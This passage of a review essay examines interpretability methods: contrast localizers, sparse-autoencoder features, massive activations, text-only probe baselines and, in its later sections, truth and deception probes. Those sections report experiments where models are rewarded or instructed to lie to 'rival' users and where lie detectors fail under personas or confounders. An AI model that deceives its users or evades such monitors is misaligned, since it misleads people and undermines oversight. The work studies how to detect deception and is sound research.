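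Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. The theory-of-mind contrast had 10 stories on each side. The arithmetic contrast had 100 problems on each side, with numbers between 100 and 200 for the hard problems and between 1 and 20 for the easy ones. For each contrast, the team removed three groups of units in turn, each containing 1% of the total:

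- the units with the highest t-values
- the units with the lowest t-values
- randomly chosen units, with 15 different selections per model

They then measured accuracy on three benchmarks of questions about false beliefs and three of mathematical and visual reasoning.

Removing the units with the highest t-values did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing random ones on any benchmark. On MATH, a set of 4,914 mathematics questions, removing the units with the lowest t-values lowered accuracy significantly more than removing either of the other groups.

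Jamaa and colleagues found this surprising because they describe the units with the lowest t-values as the least activated. But a unit that hardly reacts to either kind of prompt has a t-value near zero. The lowest t-values are strongly negative and belong to units that respond more to easy arithmetic than to hard, and these units could well be needed for mathematics. The result therefore shows that a high t-value on this contrast is a poor guide to which units a model needs, but it does not show that inactive units matter.

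The team also tested the units selected with arithmetic on three theory-of-mind benchmarks. On all three, removing these units lowered accuracy more than removing the units selected with false-belief stories. This is strong evidence against the label "theory-of-mind units", and a comparison with random units could not have provided it. To test whether the damage from removing units is specific, researchers should compare it with the damage from removing units selected with a different contrast.

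The theory-of-mind list may have been poor. A localizer returns a full list even when the data contain only noise. With 10 stories on each side and no true difference between the two sets, the top 1% of units would still have t-values above about 2.55. Reporting the t-value at the cutoff, alongside the cutoffs for several arbitrary contrasts, would show whether the list was poor. The small number of models also limits what the lack of significant differences can show, especially on the two benchmarks that used only the five vision-language models.

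*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed units that a localizer had selected and compared the model's picture-naming errors with those of people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Disturbing equally many randomly chosen units produced errors that matched the patients' equally well, at least when averaged across patients, although the location and strength of the disturbance did matter.

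### Features that respond to a few words

Researchers also use contrasts to select features of sparse autoencoders. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that supposedly represent reasoning. They compared text with step-by-step reasoning to other text and kept the 100 features with the largest standardised difference. As with a localizer, they chose how many features to keep.

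Reasoning text contains many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature could reach the top 100 by detecting one of them. For each feature, the team found the words and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few into text without any reasoning. In one version they added three words, and in another a single three-word phrase. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the share of selected features that became active ranged from 45% to 90%.

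A language model wrote new texts to test the features that did not respond to the inserted words. It produced texts that contained no reasoning but activated the features, and paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated them. No feature passed every test. The criteria are strict, since they require that changes of wording have no effect on a feature. A feature that responds to "wait" may still carry some information about reasoning. But the original contrast could not distinguish a feature for reasoning from a feature for a word common in reasoning.

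Ma and colleagues suggest that autoencoders may favour such words because of how they are trained. They write the activation for a piece of reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a recurring word and g is the rest of the reasoning, spread over k − 1 other directions. One common type of autoencoder has a penalty λ on the size of its features. In the simplest case, this shrinks every component by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that.

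If a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and there are 100 other directions, the component for the word shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The components of g have a typical size of 0.1, which is below the cutoff of 0.2, so most of them become zero. According to the formula Ma and colleagues derive, at most about 5% of the squared length of g remains. They offer this to motivate their tests, not as a model of real autoencoders, which have to learn their directions and may use other penalties.

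### Why the same units can top many rankings

Some coordinates of the residual stream take values far larger than the rest at a few tokens, often including the first. These massive activations may hardly depend on the text. They help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured their effect in ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the middle layers, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the activations.

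Any score that depends on absolute size will favour coordinates with large values. A 1% change in a coordinate with a value of 1,000 moves it by 10, while doubling a coordinate with a value of 1 moves it by only 1. A steering vector computed as a difference between means can therefore consist largely of a few coordinates that barely changed in relative terms.

The t-statistic corrects for this by dividing by the variation within each set of prompts, but averaging activations over all the tokens in a prompt creates a different problem. Suppose a coordinate is about 1,000 at the first token of every prompt and near zero at all the others. Its average is about 50 for a prompt of 20 tokens and 40 for a prompt of 25, so the average depends almost entirely on the prompt's length. If one set of prompts is consistently longer than the other, the coordinate gets an enormous t-value, even though it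 carries no information about the subject of the prompts.

The localizers for theory of mind and arithmetic both used averages over tokens. Some models split 150 into three tokens and 7 into one, which makes hard arithmetic problems longer than easy ones. Massive activations could therefore have been among the highest or lowest t-values, depending on their sign, and setting them to zero might harm almost any ability. Whether this happened in Jamaa and colleagues' experiment is unknown. The localizers for language and grammar used only the last token, which avoids this particular problem.

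Delisle and Tan found a related effect in autoencoders. They ranked features by apparent importance, measured by how much worse the model's predictions became when they switched each feature off. Then they trained a second autoencoder from a different random start and looked for matching features. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. An autoencoder can reconstruct one dominant direction from many different combinations of features, and each training run produced a different combination.

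When the team removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top features with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Leaving out the first token is simpler but does not always work. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%.

Their ranking came from switching features off rather than from a contrast, so it is indirect evidence about contrasts. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) gives a small but direct example. It used 85 philosophical prompts to select features that respond to coherent statements, contradictions or paradoxes. Several of the selected features were active on nearly every prompt, and their activity correlated with the length of the activation vector, with correlations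 as strong as 0.91. A feature like this could be selected for any contrast in which one set of prompts produces longer vectors.

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's activation vectors to point in similar directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied it in 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In Qwen3-8B, randomly chosen pairs of vectors had an average cosine of 0.99, and at one layer two directions held 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B had the same average cosine, but 98% of its variance was spread over 3,477 directions. Vectors can therefore look alike because they share a large constant offset, even if they vary in thousands of directions. Subtracting the mean vector removes the offset, but it does not help when a few directions hold most of the variance.

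Anisotropy also complicates comparisons between models. Among the models that Holmström and colleagues list, the average cosine similarity between unrelated texts ranges from 0.86 to 0.99. A cosine distance of 0.1 is therefore less than the typical distance between unrelated texts in one model and ten times the typical distance in another. Ovcharov compares shifts across 12 models without adjusting for this.

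Researchers can use arbitrary contrasts to detect such units without knowing where they come from. They can run the localizer on 100 unrelated contrasts and count how often each unit reaches the top 1%. By chance, a unit would do so about once. If a supposed theory-of-mind unit does so 40 times, its selection by the theory-of-mind localizer is very little evidence that it is specific to theory of mind.

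### The missing count

No one appears to have published a count of the units that a meaningless contrast selects in a very large language model, so the shares calculated earlier (17% to 85%, depending on the number of prompts) remain predictions. Wilam's count of neurons that respond to prompt length comes close, but it used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The 45% to 90% that Ma and colleagues report is a share of 100 features they had already selected, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all features.

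The largest model in the related evidence has 90 billion parameters and comes from the removal experiments of Jamaa and colleagues. Ovcharov's largest model and Delisle and Tan's largest model each have 70 billion. All of these are far smaller than DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters and used pseudo-concepts as a null. In one representative model, they searched for the neuron that best distinguished each concept, such as Paris, from everything else. On the sentences used for the search, the neuron's average response to the concept was about six standard deviations above its response to other text. On new sentences, the gap fell to about two, and for several concepts it was smaller than the gap for the pseudo-concepts. Much of the apparent selectivity came from picking the best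 of a very large number of neurons.

The rule used to score neurons can affect the result as much as the choice of contrast. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English and removed them. When they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, removing the "Chinese" neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the "English" neurons had a clear selective effect in only five. When they ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to each language, each effect was significant in seven of the nine models tested. A count for a meaningless contrast would therefore need to use the same scoring rule as the claim it checks.

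## Baselines computed from the text alone: places, Othello, truth and user attributes

A text-only baseline needs only the prompts and their labels, so a researcher can compute one for any published probe whose data are available. Control tasks, random networks and irrelevant prompts all require running a network. A text-only baseline is also often much harder to beat than shuffled labels. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) studies how language models encode emotions, and its best probe identified the correct emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but a classifier given only the words of each text scored 54.6%. Using the activations therefore improved accuracy by nine points over using the words alone, compared with 53 points over the shuffled-label baseline.

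In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg turns this comparison into a general scale and applies it to four well-known claims: that language models represent the locations of places, the state of an Othello board, the truth of a statement and their user's characteristics.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Let T be the target that a probe predicts, I the full input to the model, and O a simpler description of that input, which the researcher should choose before looking at the probe's score. For a continuous target, Garg defines

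floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the uncertainty about the target that remains for someone who knows O. The floor is therefore the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the simple description, and the ceiling is the highest that any could reach from the full input. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the model computes its activations from the input. The gap between the two is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

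U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. Probes for the same statistic had an R² of 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth (roughly, how much RNA the experiment read from each cell) already predicted the statistic with an R² of 0.60 on the first dataset and 0.13 on the second. The ceiling was 0.97 on both, and the probes recovered similar shares of the headroom between the sequencing-depth baseline and the ceiling, 57% on the first dataset and 52% on the second.

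For the language-model claims, the floor is the best score among several standard decoders trained on O, using the same training data as the probe. The formal definition would leave almost no headroom, because a perfect predictor could recover a name from its character sequences. In practice, the floor measures what a decoder can easily learn from the text, and the headroom is what the model adds through its knowledge or computation.

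### Place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of almost 40,000 places through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on the last token of each name to predict latitude and longitude. They also probed for the locations of places in the United States and New York City, and for the dates of historical figures, creative works and news headlines.

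A name can give away a location. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, which the team moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". To measure how much spelling reveals, Garg counted every run of two to four characters in each name and trained decoders on the counts. With the ceiling set to 1, the results were:

| Dataset | Floor from spelling (R²) | Probe, Llama-2 7B / 70B (R²) | U, 7B / 70B |
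|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

For world places and the larger model, U is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 0.77. Spelling alone can reach half to two-thirds of the probes' raw scores for world and US places, but the probes still close 63% to 77% of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score. The earlier test with random networks could not separate spelling from learned knowledge in this way.

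On New York, neither model scores reliably above the floor. The floor's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, and the larger model's score lies inside it while the smaller model's lies below it. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the largest model did relatively well on New York and suggested that big enough models might form detailed maps of cities. A larger model could equally be better at using the borough names and numbers in the strings. Their own check supports this second explanation. They left a whole borough out of the probe's training data, then measured error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to a given place's true location than that place's own predicted location was. Random predictions would give 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43 when they left the borough out.

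Even a high U for world places does not establish that the model encodes where they are. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model might only know which country each place is in, and a probe could then learn where the countries are and put every French town in the middle of France. When they left whole countries out of the probe's training data, the probe placed them in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position, which they call weak evidence that the model itself encodes location.

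Associations between words also carry geographical information. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines the same places with GloVe and fastText, which give each word a fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. The vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those for western places were closer to American universities such as Purdue. Adding word vectors to the description would make a stricter baseline than spelling, because they contain information about places that no decoder could learn from the names alone.

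### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps against another disc of its own colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games written as lists of moves. They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best nonlinear probe was right 98.3% of the time and the best linear probe 79.6%. On a network with random weights, both kinds scored at most 75%.

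Garg computed floors from three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves. The first contains only the move number and the position of the square, and gives an accuracy of 0.62. Adding whether a player used the square in the last four moves raises this to 0.66. The third also records who placed a disc on the square and how long ago, and reaches 0.80. This third summary describes the board as it would look if discs never flipped, so the headroom above it is due entirely to flipping. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

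Garg's linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.74, below the third floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, had found that a linear probe reached 99.6% when they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. In Garg's replication, this probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81 and recovered 92% of the headroom.

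The two probes used the same network, so a score below the floor does not mean a network lacks the information. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's. To identify black discs, a probe has to combine whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine them in the way required.

Garg's nonlinear probe scored 0.89 on colours and recovered only 45% of the headroom, but Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used. With the same floor, Li and colleagues' best accuracy of 98.3% would give a U (the share of headroom recovered) above 0.9. Their claim is therefore stronger than Garg's 45% suggests.

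The original baselines were easier to beat. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a probe on a random network, which is worse than always guessing "empty" (about 46%). Their other baseline, which guesses the most common state of each square at each move, scored 61.8%, almost the same as Garg's simplest description.

Interventions provide a different kind of evidence. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a square by adding the probe's direction to the residual stream, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) instead compares the internal representations of seven model families trained on the game and treats their similarity as more direct evidence than probing. The models could also resemble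 one another because they all record where players put discs, so this comparison needs a similar baseline.

### True and false statements

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used templates to write simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They took activations at the punctuation that ends each statement, subtracted the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones, and used the resulting direction as a probe. In the larger Llama-2 models, the direction from one dataset often separated true from false statements in others.

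Garg trained a classifier on the words, word pairs and short character sequences in each statement. On nine of the eleven datasets it scored between 0.45 and 0.65, where chance is about 0.5. These low scores reflect careful dataset design. For example, Marks and Tegmark chose the countries in their false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so "China" at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was true.

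On the two datasets that compare numbers, the classifier scored 0.99 and 0.97. All the numbers lie between fifty-one and ninety-nine, so if a statement of the form "x is larger than y" contains the words "than fifty", the second number is small and the statement is probably true. A probe trained and tested on these statements therefore shows little beyond their wording.

Testing on a different dataset is more informative:

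| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.55 |

In the first two rows, U is between 0.92 and 0.98. However, a classifier trained only on comparisons of English numbers cannot know what Spanish words mean. A floor at chance rules out shared wording, but the datasets may still share something other than truth.

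One candidate is the probability the model assigns to the statement. In the Spanish translations, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with Llama-2-70B's log probability for the statement, so a probe for probability would do very well there. In the negated translations the correlation is −0.89, because a model still gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe for probability would get most negated statements wrong, so the 0.96 and 0.99 in the second row are the better evidence for a representation of truth.

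The probes and classifiers in the last two rows were trained without negated or reversed statements. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" makes every true statement false but leaves the numbers unchanged, so the wording classifier gets everything wrong. The 13B probe does almost as badly, at 0.07, so it probably tracks the order of the numbers more than truth. Training on both versions cancels such cues. Garg does not calculate U for these rows because it is not meaningful when the floor is far below chance.

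Marks and Tegmark also steered the models and included a baseline close to an arbitrary contrast. They took the baseline direction from ordinary text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token and contained no true or false statements. They scored steering on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the 13B model treats false statements as confidently true. The direction from cities and negated cities scored 0.85, and the one from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70. When they steered from true to false instead, the scores were 0.97 and 0.54. The baseline may have worked so well because they steered on the Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide.

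In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a plausible reason for a model to learn a truth direction. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking truth helps to predict later text. They reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer. Neither their work nor the wording baseline distinguishes truth from what people commonly believe, a limitation that Marks and Tegmark acknowledge.

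### The user's age, gender, education and status

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that Llama-2-Chat-13B forms an internal model of the person it is talking to. The team had no suitable conversations with real users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to play users with assigned characteristics. The instructions included "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." The team then added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and trained probes on its last token.

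The probes scored 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. Garg's classifier, which used only words and character sequences, scored 0.98, 0.92, 0.97 and 0.96 respectively. All four probe scores fall within the classifier's 95% confidence intervals. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues trained for steering, scored slightly below the classifier on every attribute. U is unstable here because the classifier's scores are so close to 1. For age, the steering probe scored only about two points below the classifier, but its U is −0.78.

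Chen and colleagues took the increase in accuracy in later layers as evidence that their probes weren't just picking up the text of the conversation. But the probe's only input is the last token's vector, which starts as the vector for "is" and gradually gains information about the conversation through attention. Accuracy would rise with depth even if that information were only about words such as "homework" and "retirement".

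When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg infers that the classifier had relied partly on GPT-3.5's writing style. This is reasonable for age and socioeconomic status, where classifiers trained on Llama's own conversations did five to seven points better, but it does not follow for gender, where the Llama-trained classifier also scored only 0.77.

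Llama could still have a model of its user. The probes could hardly have scored higher even if it had one, because the conversations already reveal the answer. The steering results are better evidence. After Chen and colleagues steered the model towards contrasting groups, GPT-4 correctly matched responses to the intended groups in 93% to 100% of cases, with 30 questions per attribute. When steered towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii. In a test with 19 real people, the probes identified users' attributes 78% of the time after six turns. Nobody had told these people to reveal their age or gender, so a text classifier tested on similar conversations would make a fairer comparison, ideally with many more participants.

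### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can understate the information that the activations add. Suppose the activations encode the part of speech only of ambiguous words such as "play", while the baseline predicts every word's usual tag. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on the activations would score below the baseline even though the activations contain the information the baseline lacks. *Conditional probing* avoids this problem by measuring the gain from adding the activations to the baseline.

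This also bears on the dispute over which layer of ELMo is better at grammar. Subtracting the score for ELMo's context-free word vectors showed layer 1 adding 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and layer 2 adding 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving layer 1's lead.

Garg proves that, with ideal predictors, U can understate but never overstate what the activations add to O. The two methods agree for Othello, where adding activations to the third description changed a linear probe's accuracy by −0.001 for black and white and by 0.18 for "mine" and "yours". For the user attributes, where several probes fell below the floor, a probe on both the text and the activations might reveal a contribution that U misses.

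### When the data change

Conditional probing has no ceiling, so its gain can fall when the data become less informative, even if the model is as good as before. Garg demonstrates this with transformers trained to combine several studies of the same effect. Study i reports an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ². The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance τ² that the model has to infer from how widely the estimates scatter. Weighting the studies correctly depends on

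S = Σ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

and Garg probed the activations for log S. Here O is the list of sampling variances, and I adds the estimates. Because Garg generated the data, the floor and ceiling are known exactly:

| | Original data | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, and the conditional gain, measured with linear probes, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Both fell because the noisier estimates contained less information about τ², not because the activations had become worse. The probe recovered about the same share of the information that remained. However, the model's error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal predictor that knows τ², so a stable U does not mean that the model performs equally well.

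Headroom can also disappear because the baseline score rises. If the sampling variances were so large that τ² barely affected S, the variances alone would predict S almost perfectly. A probe's score could then rise even though the model had stopped inferring τ².

The language-model results lack this protection, because Garg could not estimate their ceilings and set them to 1. Some names, such as "City Hall", do not determine a location, so the true ceiling for places is probably below 1, which would make U too low. Underestimating a ceiling makes U too high. In the example above, estimating the ceiling for the original data with a linear decoder gave 0.63 instead of 0.82, which raised U to 0.95. The choice of ceiling does not affect whether a probe scores below the floor.

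### Choosing the description

The linear probe for Othello colours recovers 33% of the headroom above Garg's simplest description but has a U of −0.30 with the most detailed one, so the choice of description can reverse the conclusion. More training data can also strengthen a baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier based on word counts detected toxic text with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84 when trained on 500 labelled examples and 0.90 when trained on about 5,000.

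A researcher could therefore make a probe look good by choosing a weak description. Garg recommends fixing the description in advance and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting several of increasing detail. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the most common label and a classifier trained on the prompt text. But a description can also be too strong, because another large language model's reading of the text could match almost any probe.

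Researchers can also change the prompts so that simple cues suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict, on three scales, which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three ratings right 60% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers based on word counts, word sequences and sentence embeddings from another model.

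## Truth and lie probes whose labels coincide with something else

When a researcher trains a truth probe on conversations in which the model follows an instruction to be honest, every true answer in the training data is also the answer that the instructions prescribe. The probe could learn either property and get the same score. Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels can't show which it learned, because random labels match neither property. A text-only baseline can't show this either, even on truth datasets whose wording reveals little about which answers are true, because its score for truth is also its score for the prescribed answer.

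### Allies and rivals

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates the problem with a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value, so there are four cases:

| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
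|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained on ally conversations to predict the bit is the same as one trained to predict the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

For rivals, the two labels are opposites. Jayabahu scores probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), here for ranking cases labelled 1 above cases labelled 0. Swapping the labels turns a score of a into 1 − a, so on rival conversations

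AUROC for the secret bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A truth probe that scores near 0 on lies scores near 1 for the prescribed answer, so it may have been tracking the prescribed answer all along. The low score therefore may not show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

To separate the two labels, Jayabahu trained a second probe on ally and rival conversations together, with the secret bit as the label. The model also had to answer in a letter code that changed every time, so the upcoming letter did not reveal the bit. These are the AUROCs for the secret bit on rival conversations, measured at the last layer:

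| Model | Lies to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for lying to rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie to rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie to rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives all rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
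| Mistral-7B, gives all rivals the same answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first four rows, the probe trained on allies ranks the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, although the bit is still easy to read from the same activations. The last two rows come from models whose reward training went wrong, and their ally-trained probes mostly followed the truth. Aliasing can therefore lead a probe to learn the wrong thing, but does not always do so.

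The second probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, including labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model for unknown deception would not have. It may also only detect a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version of the game, the prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule for working out the bit. On an instructed Gemma model, the probe trained on both kinds of user stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying, but none of the models lied reliably in this version.

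Testing a probe on new examples of the same kind does not reveal the problem. Jayabahu tried 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording and a probe trained on a reference wording both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the rival conversations the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

### Instructions used as labels

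Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), for example, labels its instructed examples by the instruction in the system prompt. Such a label records what the model was told to do, which matches what it did only if the model obeys. With equal numbers of both instructions, Jayabahu calculates how often "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied":

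agreement = ½ × [(1 − share of lies under the honest instruction) + share of lies under the deceptive instruction]

In the game, Gemma-2-9B obeyed both the honest and the deceptive instruction every time, so the instruction label and the lie label agreed on 100% of examples and no analysis of those examples could separate them. Llama-3.1-8B lied 12% of the time under the honest instruction and 69% under the deceptive one, so its labels agreed on about 78% of examples. Only examples where the labels disagree can separate them, and at 99% agreement it takes about 2,500 examples to collect 25 of these.

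Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. For each instruction, they trained a separate probe to predict the "True" or "False" answer that the instruction called for. The probes did well under all three instructions, and Long and colleagues infer that the model's factual signal survives the deceptive one. But under the deceptive instruction the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the probe's accuracy cannot show whether the activations encode the truth or the required answer.

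### Lie detectors and role-play

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested earlier truth, lie and deception probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts. The 15 personas included a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as the default assistant and once as a persona, for 8,916 answers in total. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says.

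In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass by detecting the persona prompt, because every false answer followed one. In the second test, the team put both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicted the label.

Three further tests each set truth against one possible confounder:

- Likelihood: a scoring rule rewarded wrong answers and earlier rounds of the conversation gave them, which made the wrong answer the more probable continuation.
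- Persona belief: the prompt described a character who privately believes, say, that 7 × 6 = 13, but left the model free to disagree.
- Compliance: the prompt demanded a format such as square brackets, and the correct answer broke the rule, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, while the wrong answer "[11]" followed it.

The paper counts eight earlier probes, but its results cover nine. These are the AUROCs on Llama for ranking true answers above false ones:

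| Training data of the probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (logistic regression) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (principal components) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
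| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

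The "Did you lie?" probe's score dropped from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The probe scored 0.99 when the team placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so moving answers to a prompt that did not produce them does not by itself explain the drop.

On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below chance, most of them far below. They tended to rate a wrong answer in the required brackets as more truthful than a correct answer in the wrong brackets. The ninth probe scored 0.96, but it scored below chance on several other tests.

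Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the three confounders at least partly explain the failures under the persona prompt. The explanation is only partial, because scores on the confounder tests do not predict scores under the persona prompt very well. The probe trained on replies to the same prompt had the worst compliance score (0.03), but its score hardly fell under the persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 or higher on all three confounder tests but only 0.17 under the persona prompt, so something other than these confounders must have caused that failure.

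One could also object that a model playing a flat-earther is not lying, so a deception probe should not be expected to flag it. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition for safety reasons, since users see the same false content either way. The objection is weaker for the compliance test, which involves a wrong sum and no persona.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report the opposite error. They tested two published deception probes, one trained on paired instructions and one on role-play, on honest examples that shared surface features with deceptive ones. Both probes often classified these examples as deceptive.

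The new probe in the table was trained on true and false statements in chat format, plus questions with a system prompt instructing the model to answer wrongly. In these added examples, the true answer went against the instruction and was unlikely. Adding them raised the score under the persona prompt from 0.89 to 0.98 and the compliance score from 0.11 to 1.00. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising because the training data directly addressed that confounder.

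### Negated statements

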